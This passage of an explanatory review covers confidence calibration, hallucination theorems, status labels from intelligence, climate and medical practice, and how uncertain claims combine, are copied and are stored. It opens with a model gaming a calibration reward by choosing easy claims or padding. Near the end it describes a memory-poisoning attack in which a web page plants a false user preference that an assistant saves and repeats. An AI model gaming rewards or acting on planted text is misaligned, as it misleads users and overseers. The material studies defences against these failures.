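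It is harder to stop a model from choosing easier claims. In the experiments above, the researchers chose the questions, and only exact answers counted as correct on HotpotQA. But a request such as "Tell me about the Sydney Harbour Bridge" lets the model choose what to claim. The reward doesn't depend on how useful a claim is, so an honest confidence of 85% in the opening year earns 0.72 on average, while an honest 99% in the statement that the bridge is in Australia earns 0.98.

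The way rewards for several claims are combined changes the problem but does not solve it. If the reward is the average over all claims, the best response is a single safe claim. If it is the sum, every extra claim with some chance of being true adds to the total, so padding increases the reward. Counting the whole response as correct only if every claim is true would heavily penalize detail. Ten independent claims with a 90% chance each would all be true only 35% of the time, so the response would earn about 0.12, compared with 0.81 for any one claim alone.

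Kalai and colleagues want a model to give the most useful response that meets the confidence threshold. If it isn't confident enough to give an exact birthday, it might say "sometime in autumn". Training a model to do this would require measuring usefulness as well as accuracy, and people may disagree about how useful an exact date is.

### Must a calibrated model make things up?

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) contains a theorem that seems to limit all such training. The theorem concerns hallucinations, or plausible but false statements, about arbitrary facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday.

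The argument starts from a result that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of the training data made up of facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how often new text will state a fact that the training data lacks. If half of the lunch reports in the data appear only once, about half of future reports should describe unseen lunches. A model that matches real text must therefore describe unseen lunches about half the time. Nothing in the training data shows which of those lunches happened, and far more possible lunches never happened than did, so almost all of these reports will be false.

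For a training set of n documents, the simplest version of the bound holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

Here M is the share of facts that appear exactly once, F is the number of facts, and H is the number of possible false statements. If M is 0.5, n is one million and false statements outnumber facts a million to one, a perfectly calibrated model would hallucinate at least 49% of the time on this kind of fact.

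The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each document states at most one such fact, that the world doesn't change and that the model generates text without a prompt. Real data and prompts would probably make errors more common. The most important assumption is that, after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The proof therefore doesn't cover arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason for a model to invent references to published articles, because most real references appear many times.

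In this theorem, a model is "calibrated" if the probability that it generates a statement matches how often the statement occurs in real text. This differs from the meaning in the rest of this discussion and does not concern a score that the model writes next to an answer. A model could describe a lunch and add "0.1%", or say that it doesn't know, and its stated confidence could be perfectly calibrated. The theorem therefore does not rule out the aim of RLCR.

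The result also does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues extended it to cover prompts and "I don't know" answers. They point out that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, use a calculator for sums and decline everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be miscalibrated in the theorem's sense because its output would not match the distribution of real text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the paper, likewise says that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when uncertain.

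*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) supports the link between hallucination and facts that appear only once in the training data. In its controlled simulations, hallucination rose roughly in line with those facts' share of the data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated in the theorem's sense and in some cases halved its hallucinations.

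Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether giving up calibration would be enough to avoid hallucination. They keep the assumptions that facts are rare and that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and show that hallucination depends on how often a model produces statements outside its training data. Any model that produces such statements will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone cannot prevent this. A model that only repeated its error-free training data would avoid hallucination but could not state any fact missing from that data.

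## How do status labels work, and can they be calibrated?

Recalibration and training both adjust numbers, but many systems show the reader a word instead. Calibrating a label requires first deciding how often claims with that label should be true. Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and medical researchers faced this problem long before AI developers did, and the categories they devised measure different things.

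### Kent's odds table

In March 1951, a US intelligence report concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". The chairman of the State Department's planning staff then asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials who had approved the wording, what odds the phrase stood for. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of his board, who had also agreed to the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

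Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give phrases about probability fixed meanings. They first assigned separate odds to each of 11 phrases, but their evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions. They then started from the odds instead and settled on five bands.

| Phrase | Odds | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
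| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

By this table, Kent should have called the attack "probable". The table has no phrase for a 15% chance, which falls between the two lowest bands.

Kent and Foster reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned modifiers such as "serious". "Possible" therefore described the state of the evidence rather than a low probability.

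Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought this precision was bogus. They also pointed out that many readers would miss the defined meanings however carefully analysts used them, and Kent conceded this. A survey reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other terms. According to a CIA editor's note to Kent's essay, his efforts to quantify such judgments did not prevail.

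### Likelihood and the strength of the evidence

An example in Kent's essay also shows that an odds table can't convey how strong the evidence for a claim is. An officer describes an airfield in an aerial photograph as "almost certainly" military, because the only aircraft on it are military and the buildings match those at known bases. The officer adds that its owners will "probably" extend the runways, a guess with almost no evidence behind it. From the two phrases, a reader can tell that the second claim is less likely, but not that its basis is so much weaker.

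Modern American intelligence reports treat likelihood and confidence separately. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines seven bands of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Analysts also explain how confident they are in the basis for a judgment. This confidence depends on the sources, the reasoning and their understanding of the topic. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. But it doesn't define "high confidence", so two agencies could use the phrase differently and both comply.

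The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, also has two scales. Its confidence scale combines the quality and consistency of the evidence with the level of agreement about it. Its likelihood scale uses percentage ranges that differ from the American ones. "Likely" means 66–100% in an IPCC report and 55–80% in an intelligence report, so a claim with a 60% chance of being true is "likely" only in the intelligence report.

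In medicine, many guideline panels use GRADE, a system for rating how certain researchers can be about a treatment's estimated effect. Evidence from randomized trials starts at "high" and evidence from observational studies usually starts at "low". Reviewers lower the rating for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or too few patients, and can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. Evidence from good trials that a treatment makes no difference can also be rated "high", so a high rating doesn't mean that the treatment works.

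| Scale | What the category measures | Categories | Defined frequency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI likelihood | Chance of an event | Seven, from 1–5% to 95–99% | Yes |
| ODNI confidence | Strength of the basis for a judgment | Levels such as "high", without definitions | No |
| IPCC likelihood | Chance of an outcome | Seven, from 0–1% to 99–100% | Yes |
| IPCC confidence | Evidence and agreement | Five, from "very low" to "very high" | No |
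| GRADE | Certainty about the size of an effect | Four, from "very low" to "high" | No |

When a label has a defined frequency, researchers can check forecasts that use it against events. David Mandel and Alan Barnes did this in a 2014 study of about 1,500 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The forecasts separated events that happened from those that didn't, and they were well calibrated, with some underconfidence.

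Readers may still understand the words differently from how they are officially defined. David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and found that these readers interpreted the terms as less extreme than the IPCC intended. Showing the percentages next to the words helped.

Ratings of evidence are harder to test, because a rating such as "moderate" includes no figure for how often the estimate will hold up. Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues tested such ratings by grading the medical evidence available at earlier dates and checking whether the estimated effects stayed stable as more studies arrived. The grades predicted stability poorly. They can still be useful summaries of the evidence, but readers shouldn't treat them as probabilities.

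### Wikidata's ranks

Wikidata, the public database that supplies facts to Wikipedia and many other services, uses a different kind of label, giving each statement a rank of "preferred", "normal" or "deprecated". Normal is the default. Editors use "preferred" for the best or most current value and "deprecated" for a value they consider wrong but want to keep on record. A city might have ten population figures from ten censuses, with only the newest marked preferred.

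The ranks mainly affect which values a search returns. A standard search for a city's population returns the preferred figure, or the normal ones if none is preferred, and leaves out the deprecated ones. A rank therefore compares a statement only with others about the same property. A village's single unsourced population figure may have the same "normal" rank as nine of a capital city's ten carefully sourced figures.

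*Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (Vitali and Pasqual, 2026) calls Wikidata's ranks an informal mechanism, since each application decides what a rank implies about truth. Someone could measure how often preferred statements are correct, but the result would depend heavily on the subject. It also wouldn't test the label, because Wikidata doesn't specify how often preferred statements should be correct, and editors can prefer a figure simply because it is newer.

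### Wording chosen from confidence and origin

In *Truth for Believable AI*, Cochinescu (2026) tested a design in which software around a language model records where each claim came from and how confident the system is in it. Together, these determine whether the reply asserts the claim, hedges it or declines to answer.

| Origin of the claim | Confidence below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or more |
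|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | Decline | Weak hedge | Assert |
| A retrieved document | Weak hedge | Strong hedge | Assert |
| Inference from another claim | Decline | Weak hedge | Strong hedge |
| The user said so | Weak hedge | Strong hedge | Strong hedge |

In this design, a "strong hedge" expresses more confidence than a weak one. The software identifies a claim's origin from the step that produced it, so the model doesn't have to report it. The confidence score is the lower of two numbers, the average token probability of the answer and the share of eight further samples that agree with it. The software never states an inferred claim outright, however high its score.

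Four combinations in the table can produce a strong hedge. A reader who sees "I believe" can't tell whether a document moderately supported the claim, the system derived it or the user supplied it earlier. The American intelligence standard separates likelihood from evidence to avoid this kind of confusion.

Cochinescu ran the design on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model with half a billion parameters, in 120 scripted conversations about 60 countries, their capitals and their continents. Half of the users' statements and corrections were false. An ablation, which removes one part of a system at a time to see what it contributes, gave these rates of confident false statements:

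| Version | Confident false statements |
|---|---|
| Always assert | 8.7% |
| Confidence bands without provenance | 3.1% |
| Full design | 1.8% |

Most of the improvement came from using confidence. Provenance reduced the rate by another 1.2 points, less than the two-point minimum Cochinescu had set in advance for success. The full design answered in 83.3% of cases, compared with 92.5% for the version that always asserted. Each version drew its own random sequence of retrieved documents, so provenance may not be the only cause of the small difference between the last two rows.

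The calibration test failed for a reason already seen in System B. Cochinescu assigned nominal confidences of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 to weak hedges, strong hedges and assertions. The version that always asserted had an ECE between 0.0025 and 0.035, because about 90% of its answers happened to be right, which matched the nominal confidence of 0.9. The full design had an ECE of 0.25 to 0.27. It gave 660 answers as strong hedges, with a nominal confidence of 0.6, but 96.8% of them were correct. Of the 660, 609 were inferences that the design didn't allow the system to assert.

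After seeing this failure, Cochinescu added a check of discrimination, based on the strength of the wording. The full design had an AUROC of 0.653, and a simpler version that used only confidence thresholds, without provenance, had 0.715. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the result doesn't establish that provenance made discrimination worse, but it shows no sign that provenance helped.

The source of the confidence score mattered more. The full design had an AUROC of 0.661 with sampling agreement alone, but 0.410, worse than chance, with token probability alone. With token probability, bare assertions were right 80% of the time and strong hedges 96%. The small model often gave high token probabilities to fluent wrong answers, which the design then asserted. The design also hedged accurate inferences because of where they came from.

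These intervals treat each conversation as independent, but all 120 used the same 60 countries. When Cochinescu allowed for this, the interval for sampling agreement widened from 0.60–0.73 to 0.45–0.89, and the interval for token probability also included 0.5. A larger set of facts could therefore change both results. Cochinescu did not test whether people trusted the wording.

### Labels from numeric thresholds

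Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, propose a standard record to accompany each AI answer, with links between claims and evidence, numerical scores and a status label. One version of the specification has six labels: speculative, contested, outdated, stable, probable and uncertain. Software checks the rules in that order and applies the first one that fits. The rules for two of them are:

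Stable: grounded confidence ≥ 0.65, evidence ≥ 0.60, coherence ≥ 0.72 and attributed mass ≥ 0.65

Probable: evidence ≥ 0.35 and declared confidence ≥ 0.45, or grounded confidence ≥ 0.55

Declared confidence is the figure the system reports. Grounded confidence is a separate figure calculated from components that are also kept in the record. If an answer has a declared confidence of 0.90 and a grounded confidence of 0.55, a reviewer can see from the gap of 0.35 that the declared confidence is higher than its recorded basis supports. Neither figure is necessarily calibrated, because the formula does not require comparing either one with outcomes.

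Coherence and evidence are also scores, and attributed mass is an attribution score. Suppose a claim scores exactly the minimum on each condition for "stable". If its evidence score drops from 0.60 to 0.59, the label becomes "probable", although the claim has barely changed. The rule for "probable" also allows a declared confidence of 0.45. If that figure were an accurate probability, the system would be labelling a claim "probable" when it was more likely false than true.

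The specification sensibly requires a system to record an unavailable score as missing, with a reason, instead of entering zero. It also has the system skip any condition that needs a missing score. So a claim whose age nobody can determine can't be labelled "outdated", but it can still be labelled "stable", because the rule for "stable" doesn't use freshness.

The specification is useful only if software implements it correctly. Ozturk and Aydiner examined one real record from their own system, and it failed several checks, including the one for missing values. The six-label formula is also optional in the specification, and their live system does not use it.

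### A support score that rewards contradictions

Evidence scores are difficult to compute. The KLM paper reports a problem with its lexical support measure, which is based on how many words a claim shares with the evidence. Suppose the claim is "The bridge opened in 1931" and the evidence is "The bridge opened in 1932". The sentences share nearly every word, so the evidence gets a high score even though it contradicts the claim.

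Ozturk and Aydiner built a test set that included 64 claims contradicted by their evidence and 12 that their evidence didn't address. A good measure of support should score the unaddressed claims higher than the contradicted ones. The AUROC for this comparison was 0.008, below the 0.65 needed to pass. The unaddressed claim scored higher in only about six of the 768 possible pairs. Contradicted claims even had a higher average score than supported ones, 0.89 compared with 0.78.

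An AUROC this close to zero means that the measure separated the two groups almost perfectly, but in the wrong order. Reversing the scores wouldn't produce a measure of support, because text that supports a claim also shares words with it, and the method cannot distinguish agreement from disagreement about the same subject.

According to the author who built the system, this measure appears in the record as supplementary information and isn't used to calculate either grounded confidence or the label. The failure therefore doesn't show that KLM labels are wrong, but it is a reason for reviewers to check what an "evidence" score measures before accepting a label calculated from it.

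A second tool, which checks for conflicting numbers, dates, names and negations, failed its acceptance test, and the live system's scores don't use it. It had seemed much better than the first on a new set of constructed examples, where it caught 52 of 59 contradictions and wrongly flagged three of 26 supported claims. On real answers, the main version caught only 33 of the 59 answers that contained invented material and wrongly flagged 46 of the 137 clean ones.

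Ozturk founded Nage AI, the company that develops the system and maintains the specification, and Aydiner advises it. They disclose this conflict of interest and report their failures at length, but no outside group has replicated the results.

Validation of the labels is also still only proposed. One planned check would recalculate each label from its recorded scores to catch software errors. In another, people would compare the label with the evidence and the system's behaviour, which could reveal a misleading label. Neither check would measure how often claims labelled "stable" are true.

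### How to test a promised frequency

Calibrating a label requires first defining what makes a claim correct. For example, whether the Sydney Harbour Bridge took eight years to build depends on which date counts as the start of construction. The rules for rounding, dates and partly correct claims should be set before anyone sees the results.

The next step is to promise a frequency. Suppose a developer promises that 95% of claims labelled "established" are true. A reviewer draws 200 such claims at random from the system's actual output, and experts check them without seeing the scores or labels. They find that 176 are true:

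176 / 200 = 88%

The 95% interval runs from about 83% to 92%, so the label falls short of the promised 95% rate. If the true rate were 95%, the chance of finding 176 or fewer true claims in a sample of 200 would be less than 1 in 10,000.

Smaller samples can hide the problem. If 18 of 20 sampled claims were true, the share would be 90%, but the interval would run from about 70% to 97%. It would include the promised 95% mainly because the sample was so small. Even if 190 of 200 claims were true, exactly the promised share, the interval would still extend down to 91%. A developer who promises at least 95% would need a larger sample, or a higher share of true claims, to demonstrate it.

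A sample with several claims from the same article or about the same event can be less informative than the same number of unrelated claims, as happened with Cochinescu's repeated countries. The reviewer can spread the sample over more articles or use the bootstrap described earlier, resampling whole articles.

Claims that the experts can't settle need a rule as well. Suppose that of the 24 claims not confirmed as true, only 14 are false and ten remain unresolved. Leaving out those ten would raise the share to 176 of 190, or 93%. If all ten were in fact true, the share would be 186 of 200, with an interval from about 89% to 96%, and the test would no longer rule out the promise. Reporting the result both with the unresolved claims counted as false and with them counted as true shows how much they affect it.

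If a label clearly fails to meet its promise, the developer can lower the promise or make the label harder to get. A promise of at least 80% would be defensible given the original result, though readers may not expect "established" to mean 80%. Keeping the 95% promise would require a stricter rule, such as a higher evidence threshold. The developer would then have to test that rule on new claims, as with a recalibration map.

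Some labels stand for a range of probabilities, and such a label is miscalibrated if the claims that receive it are true more often than the range allows. If "likely" means 55% to 80% but 92% of the claims labeled "likely" are true, the label makes readers doubt claims they could safely accept. If 70% were true, the label would fit its definition, but that average could still hide differences between subjects, like those between the legal and geography claims earlier. The reviewer should therefore also check each subject separately.

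The labels also need to separate claims by how likely they are to be true. If 88% of "established" claims and 86% of "probable" ones are true, readers have little reason to distinguish the two labels, even if the stated rate for each is accurate. A system could also reach the promised 95% by using "established" only for trivial claims. The same problem arises when training rewards accurate confidence.

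### Labels about evidence or origin

The same procedure would give the wrong answer for "contested". For example, Vitali and Pasqual describe a long dispute over who painted *Salvator Mundi*, in which the attribution to Leonardo da Vinci competes with at least six other theories. The claim "Leonardo painted *Salvator Mundi*" is therefore contested, and the label is correct whether or not he painted it. If 60% of the claims a system labels "contested" turned out to be true, that wouldn't make the label 60% accurate.

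Testing the label "contested" means checking whether informed sources disagree about a claim. Reviewers could look for serious disagreement about a sample of claims without knowing which ones the system had labelled. They would also need a definition of serious disagreement, because almost every claim is disputed by someone online. If two reviewers often reach different verdicts on the same claims, the definition is too vague to test the label.

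A sample used to check a status label should include claims without the label. Suppose a system labels 500 of its 10,000 claims "contested". Reviewers confirm the dispute in 85% of a sample of these, but they also find disputes in 10% of a sample from the other 9,500. The system has then correctly labelled about 425 contested claims and missed about 950, so it catches only about 31% of the contested claims. A reader could trust the label when it appears but should conclude very little from its absence.

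Under the KLM rules, a claim is contested if its coherence score is below 0.40 and its evidence score is at least 0.20. Testing would show whether these thresholds pick out real disputes. This rule is applied before the rules for "stable" and "probable", so a contested claim carries no indication of how likely it is. The IPCC avoids this problem by reporting agreement and likelihood on separate scales.

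A correct "contested" label can also go out of date. Vitali and Pasqual give the example of stomach ulcers, which doctors long attributed mainly to stress, lifestyle and excess acid. In the early 1980s, researchers proposed a bacterium as the cause, and clinical studies later settled the debate in their favour. In a more recent theory, the bacterium is still the main cause, but painkillers and stress contribute. Reviewers therefore have to judge a label by the state of the debate when the system applied it, which is more complicated when systems store labels for later use.

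Labels of origin, such as "inferred" or "according to a source", need another test. Vitali and Pasqual point out that whether a source made a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. Archbishop Ussher did say that the Earth was created in 4004 BC, so attributing the claim to him is correct even though the claim is false. They also note that "X proves" commits a writer to a claim more strongly than "X supposes", while most databases record both as "according to X". Their proposed framework uses such differences to control when software may treat an attributed claim as fact.

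A reviewer could test the label "inferred" by checking a complete record of what the software did to see whether the system derived the claim from other claims or copied it from a document. The result doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. In Cochinescu's experiment, more than 96% of the inferences that the system expressed as strong hedges were right, and "inferred" would have been the correct label for the wrong ones too.

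Verifying that an answer relied on a particular source is harder, because a model may state a fact it learned elsewhere and add a matching citation afterwards. One method is to change the source and see whether the answer changes. Ozturk and Aydiner altered a value in a source in five cases, and all five answers used the new value. This is better evidence of reliance than a citation alone, but five cases are few, and they did not complete the rest of the planned test.

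## What happens to scores when claims are combined, stored and reused?

The tests in the previous section check labels on single claims. But AI systems also combine claims into conclusions, save them and reuse them weeks later. Accurate scores for the separate claims don't guarantee an accurate score for the result.

### Ten claims at 90%

Suppose a history of the Sydney Harbour Bridge relies on ten claims, each with a calibrated score of 0.9. The chance that all ten are true depends on how their errors are related, which the scores don't show.

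| Relationship between the claims | Chance that all ten are true |
|---|---|
| They are always true together or false together | 0.90 |
| They are independent | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 |
| Exactly one of them is always false | 0 |

In all three cases, nine of the ten claims are true on average. The first case could arise if every claim came from one document that is either genuine or forged. In general, for n claims with probabilities p_1 to p_n,

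max(0, Σ p_i − (n − 1)) ≤ Pr(all true) ≤ the lowest p_i

Someone who doesn't know how the claims are related can only rely on the lower limit. To guarantee a 90% chance that all ten claims are true, each would need a score of 0.99. A conclusion that follows logically from the ten claims is at least as probable as all of them being true together, and may be more probable because it could be true even if some of the claims are false.

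Even weak dependence between claims affects the chance that every claim in a long list is true. Lin and colleagues derive the effect from the correlation between each claim's truth and the truth of all the claims before it. If that correlation is 0.1 throughout, the chance that all ten claims are true rises from 0.35 to about 0.43.

They also measured dependence in AI agents, treating each step of a task like a claim that can be right or wrong. In ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks, steps tended to succeed together for both models tested, so multiplying the steps' separate success rates underestimated the chance of completing them all. On chains of questions, they found a small correlation in only one of four conditions. Positive dependence can't explain multiplied confidence scores that are far above an agent's actual success rate, so in that case the scores for the steps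 need checking. Multiplication also assumes that one failed step ruins the task, which isn't true of an agent that can retry.

A simpler rule gives the conclusion the lowest score among its premises. This is the upper limit in the formula, so it is the most optimistic score possible. It is exact when the least likely claim guarantees the others, as "the bridge opened in March 1932" guarantees "the bridge opened in the 1930s". Otherwise it is too high, and adding another hundred claims at 0.9 wouldn't change it. Cochinescu's design also takes the lower of two numbers, but that choice is cautious because both are estimates for the same claim. The lowest premise score is still useful for deciding which premise to check first.

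### The lottery paradox

Suppose a system labels a claim "established" when its probability is above 0.95. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, "ticket 1 will lose" has a probability of 0.99, so the system labels it "established". It does the same for the other 99 tickets. If the system also labels any combination of established claims "established", it will give that label to "every ticket will lose", which has a probability of 0. Raising the threshold to 0.999 doesn't solve the problem, because the same thing happens with 10,000 tickets.

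The philosopher Henry Kyburg described this paradox in 1961. In *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, Douven sets out the three principles that conflict. The first is the Lockean thesis, that it is rational to believe a claim if and only if it is rational to give it a degree of belief above some threshold. The second is that if two beliefs are rational, it is also rational to believe their conjunction. The third is that it is never rational to believe a contradiction.

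Kyburg gave up the principle that someone who accepts each of several claims should also accept their conjunction. On his view, each claim can keep its label, but a combination of claims needs its own assessment. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, partly restores the principle as a "lossy" rule. He also argues that inconsistent beliefs can sometimes be rational. For example, suppose a database labels 10,000 claims as established and 95% of them are true. Its owner can reasonably keep every label while believing that about 500 of the claims are false, because dropping all the claims would discard 9,500 true ones.

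A second reply is to stop sorting claims into accepted and unaccepted ones and report only probabilities. "Established" would then be shorthand for a range of scores and would not justify treating a claim as simply true. A third reply is that lottery claims should not be labelled "established", because the only evidence that a ticket will lose is the odds, which are the same for the winning ticket. But ordinary claims can also fall below the threshold when combined. Two independent claims from good newspapers, each 96% likely to be true, have only a 92% chance of both being true.

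Kyburg's reply is the most practical for a system that stores labels, because the labels stay useful for single claims and the system needs a new calculation only when it combines claims.

### MYCIN's certainty factors

In the mid-1970s, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan needed a way to combine uncertain evidence in MYCIN, an expert system for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections. As Heckerman explains in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, other medical systems usually assumed that a patient had exactly one of the listed diseases and that, for any given disease, the pieces of evidence were independent. These assumptions were often wrong. Shortliffe and Buchanan also wanted to avoid treating partial evidence for a disease as partial evidence against it.

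Their certainty factor runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much a piece of evidence changes belief in a hypothesis. Two positive factors for the same hypothesis combine as

CF = CF₁ + CF₂ − CF₁ × CF₂

so 0.5 and 0.9 give 0.95. When a rule had several conditions that all needed to hold, the model used the lowest factor among them.

Heckerman uses news reports about the 1986 Chernobyl disaster to show how the formula can mislead. Radio, television and a newspaper report that thousands of people have died, but all three got the story from one telephone interview. If each report has a certainty factor of 0.6, the formula gives a combined factor of 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. But if the reports only repeat the interview, the second and third add no evidence, and the factor should stay at 0.6.

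The formula agrees exactly with probability theory if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976) had already shown that a substantial part of the model was equivalent to probability theory with an assumption of independence, so the model still had the problem it was meant to fix. In *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), Heckerman adds that the model's assumptions rarely hold in practice.

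A certainty factor is also easy to mistake for a probability. On Heckerman's interpretation, a certainty factor of 0.936 multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by about 15.6, which would raise a probability of 10% to only 63%.

Another of his examples shows why a stored score needs a record of the evidence behind it. Neighbours phone a man to say that his burglar alarm is ringing, which makes a burglary more likely. He then hears on the radio about an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm. The news makes it even more likely that the alarm rang but less likely that there was a burglary. A system that stored only a high score for "the alarm rang" couldn't determine whether to raise or lower the score for "there was a burglary".

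### Dempster-Shafer theory

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory that can distinguish ignorance from evenly balanced evidence. Gordon and Shortliffe, in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, illustrate it with a patient whose jaundice has four possible causes: hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones and pancreatic cancer. Giving each cause a 25% probability could mean that the doctor knows nothing or has good evidence that all four are equally likely. In Dempster-Shafer theory, a doctor who knows nothing assigns all belief to the whole set of four and none to any single cause.

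Suppose one test supports "hepatitis or cirrhosis" to degree 0.6. The other 0.4 stays with the whole set of four possible diseases, so it doesn't count against those two. A second test counts against hepatitis to degree 0.7, which means it supports the set of the other three. Dempster's rule multiplies the amounts and assigns each product to whatever the two sets have in common. Cirrhosis is the only disease in both "hepatitis or cirrhosis" and the set of three, so it gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

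The theory then gives each disease an interval. The lower bound is the belief that directly supports that diagnosis, and the upper bound is the most belief the evidence allows. The interval is 0.42 to 1 for cirrhosis and 0 to 0.30 for hepatitis.

The rule can give strange results when sources conflict. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor gives meningitis 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01, while another gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025) works through the calculation. The rule multiplies the doctors' scores for each pair of diagnoses and discards the pairs that disagree, whose products add up to 0.9999. Only the tumour remains, with 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dividing by the remaining total, also 0.0001, raises its score to 1, so a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely comes out as certain.

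Multiplying the doctors' figures as ordinary probabilities and rescaling them would give the same answer, because each doctor gave the other's main diagnosis a probability of zero. If each had given the other's diagnosis 0.001 and their own 0.989, the combined probability of a tumour would be about 5%. The example is therefore also a reason to avoid scores of exactly 0. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* reports the common advice to check how much the sources conflict before accepting the result. In Zadeh's case, a conflict of 0.9999 suggests that at least one doctor is unreliable or that the list of diagnoses is incomplete.

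Dempster's rule doesn't solve the Chernobyl problem either. When two pieces of evidence support the same single hypothesis, it reduces to MYCIN's formula.

### Counting one source twice

Language models can make the same mistake as MYCIN's formula. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed four models news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

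| Model | One report | Three identical copies from different outlets | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The models could not have identified the claims as false, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. Their mistake was counting copies as extra evidence. The increase in acceptance from one report to three copies was statistically significant only for Llama and phi4. Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, so it seems to have responded to the number of outlets. Llama and phi4 both accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three.

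Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overcorrected. Three copies of one story should count as much as a single report. The model accepted a single report 64% of the time, but with the note it never accepted three copies. When it could also answer "unsure", it did so for every claim.

Software linked 18.9% of 200,000 English-language news articles to a near-copy at another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. Metales and colleagues therefore propose showing the model only one report from each group of copies. In a test that inserted claims into real articles, this reduced phi4's acceptance of copied lies from 57–67% to 9%.

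The remedy depends on finding the copies. Comparing texts caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the versions that language models had reworded. A second test checked whether a report named any new people, places or organizations. It was good at catching reworded versions but detected only 17% of real articles that drew on the same source in less obvious ways.

An AI system can also count its own earlier output as independent evidence. Suppose an assistant reads a newspaper article about the bridge, writes a summary and saves it. A month later, it searches its files, finds both the article and the summary, and treats them as two sources that agree. If the summary contains an error, a second summary based on the first may repeat the error and appear to confirm it. As one safeguard, *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) proposes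 storing source passages separately from the claims a model derives from them, and linking every derived claim to its passage.

Using several models doesn't remove the problem. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three agents that share a model family, a document collection or an earlier model's output may provide much less independent information than their number suggests. It also found that a model adopts another source's error more readily when it already finds the wrong answer plausible. In an example from *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), one agent writes that Boeing's costs rose by 8.3%, and a reviewing agent approves the text for its "sound reasoning". The reviewer has no source documents, so its approval adds no evidence for the figure.

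### "Stored Is Not Supported"

He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, propose safeguards for assistants with long-term memory. The safeguards cover claims about the assistant, its user and the people or organizations they deal with, but not general knowledge. In their example, an assistant reads a web page containing a planted statement that the user prefers to share data publicly. The assistant saves the statement in the user's profile and later tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

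The design gives each stored claim a type based on its origin:

| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Grounded in a record | Observed event, attributed report |
| Derived from other entries | Fixed calculation, interpretation of memory, recorded belief |
| Unverified | Knowledge from the model's training, unverified retrieved text, probabilistic interpretation, hypothesis |

A message from the user can support "the user said the meeting is on Friday" as an attributed report, but it can't justify recording the meeting as an observed event. No entry that depends on unverified material can become either type, so the planted statement would remain unverified however often the assistant summarized it.

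The design traces claims back to their original sources and counts two claims as independent only if both have acceptable sources and share none of them. Two summaries of one conversation would not count as independent. But the design can use only recorded links, so it would treat two newspaper reports copied from the same agency story as independent if nobody had recorded the connection.

The safeguards operate at three points. The first controls which claims enter the assistant's memory, and the second limits which of those claims the model can see for a given user and task. The third checks the model's draft before the user sees it, because a model can invent a claim even if its memory contains no errors.

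For each claim in the draft, the software returns "supported", "unknown" or "unavailable". It can also flag claims as conflicted, stale or withheld from this user. A claim can therefore be both supported and conflicted, whereas KLM's rules would give it only one label. "Unknown" means the available records don't support the claim, and the assistant must not present it as false. "Supported" means the claim meets the system's rules for evidence. It doesn't guarantee how often such claims are true or settle whether anyone is justified in believing them.

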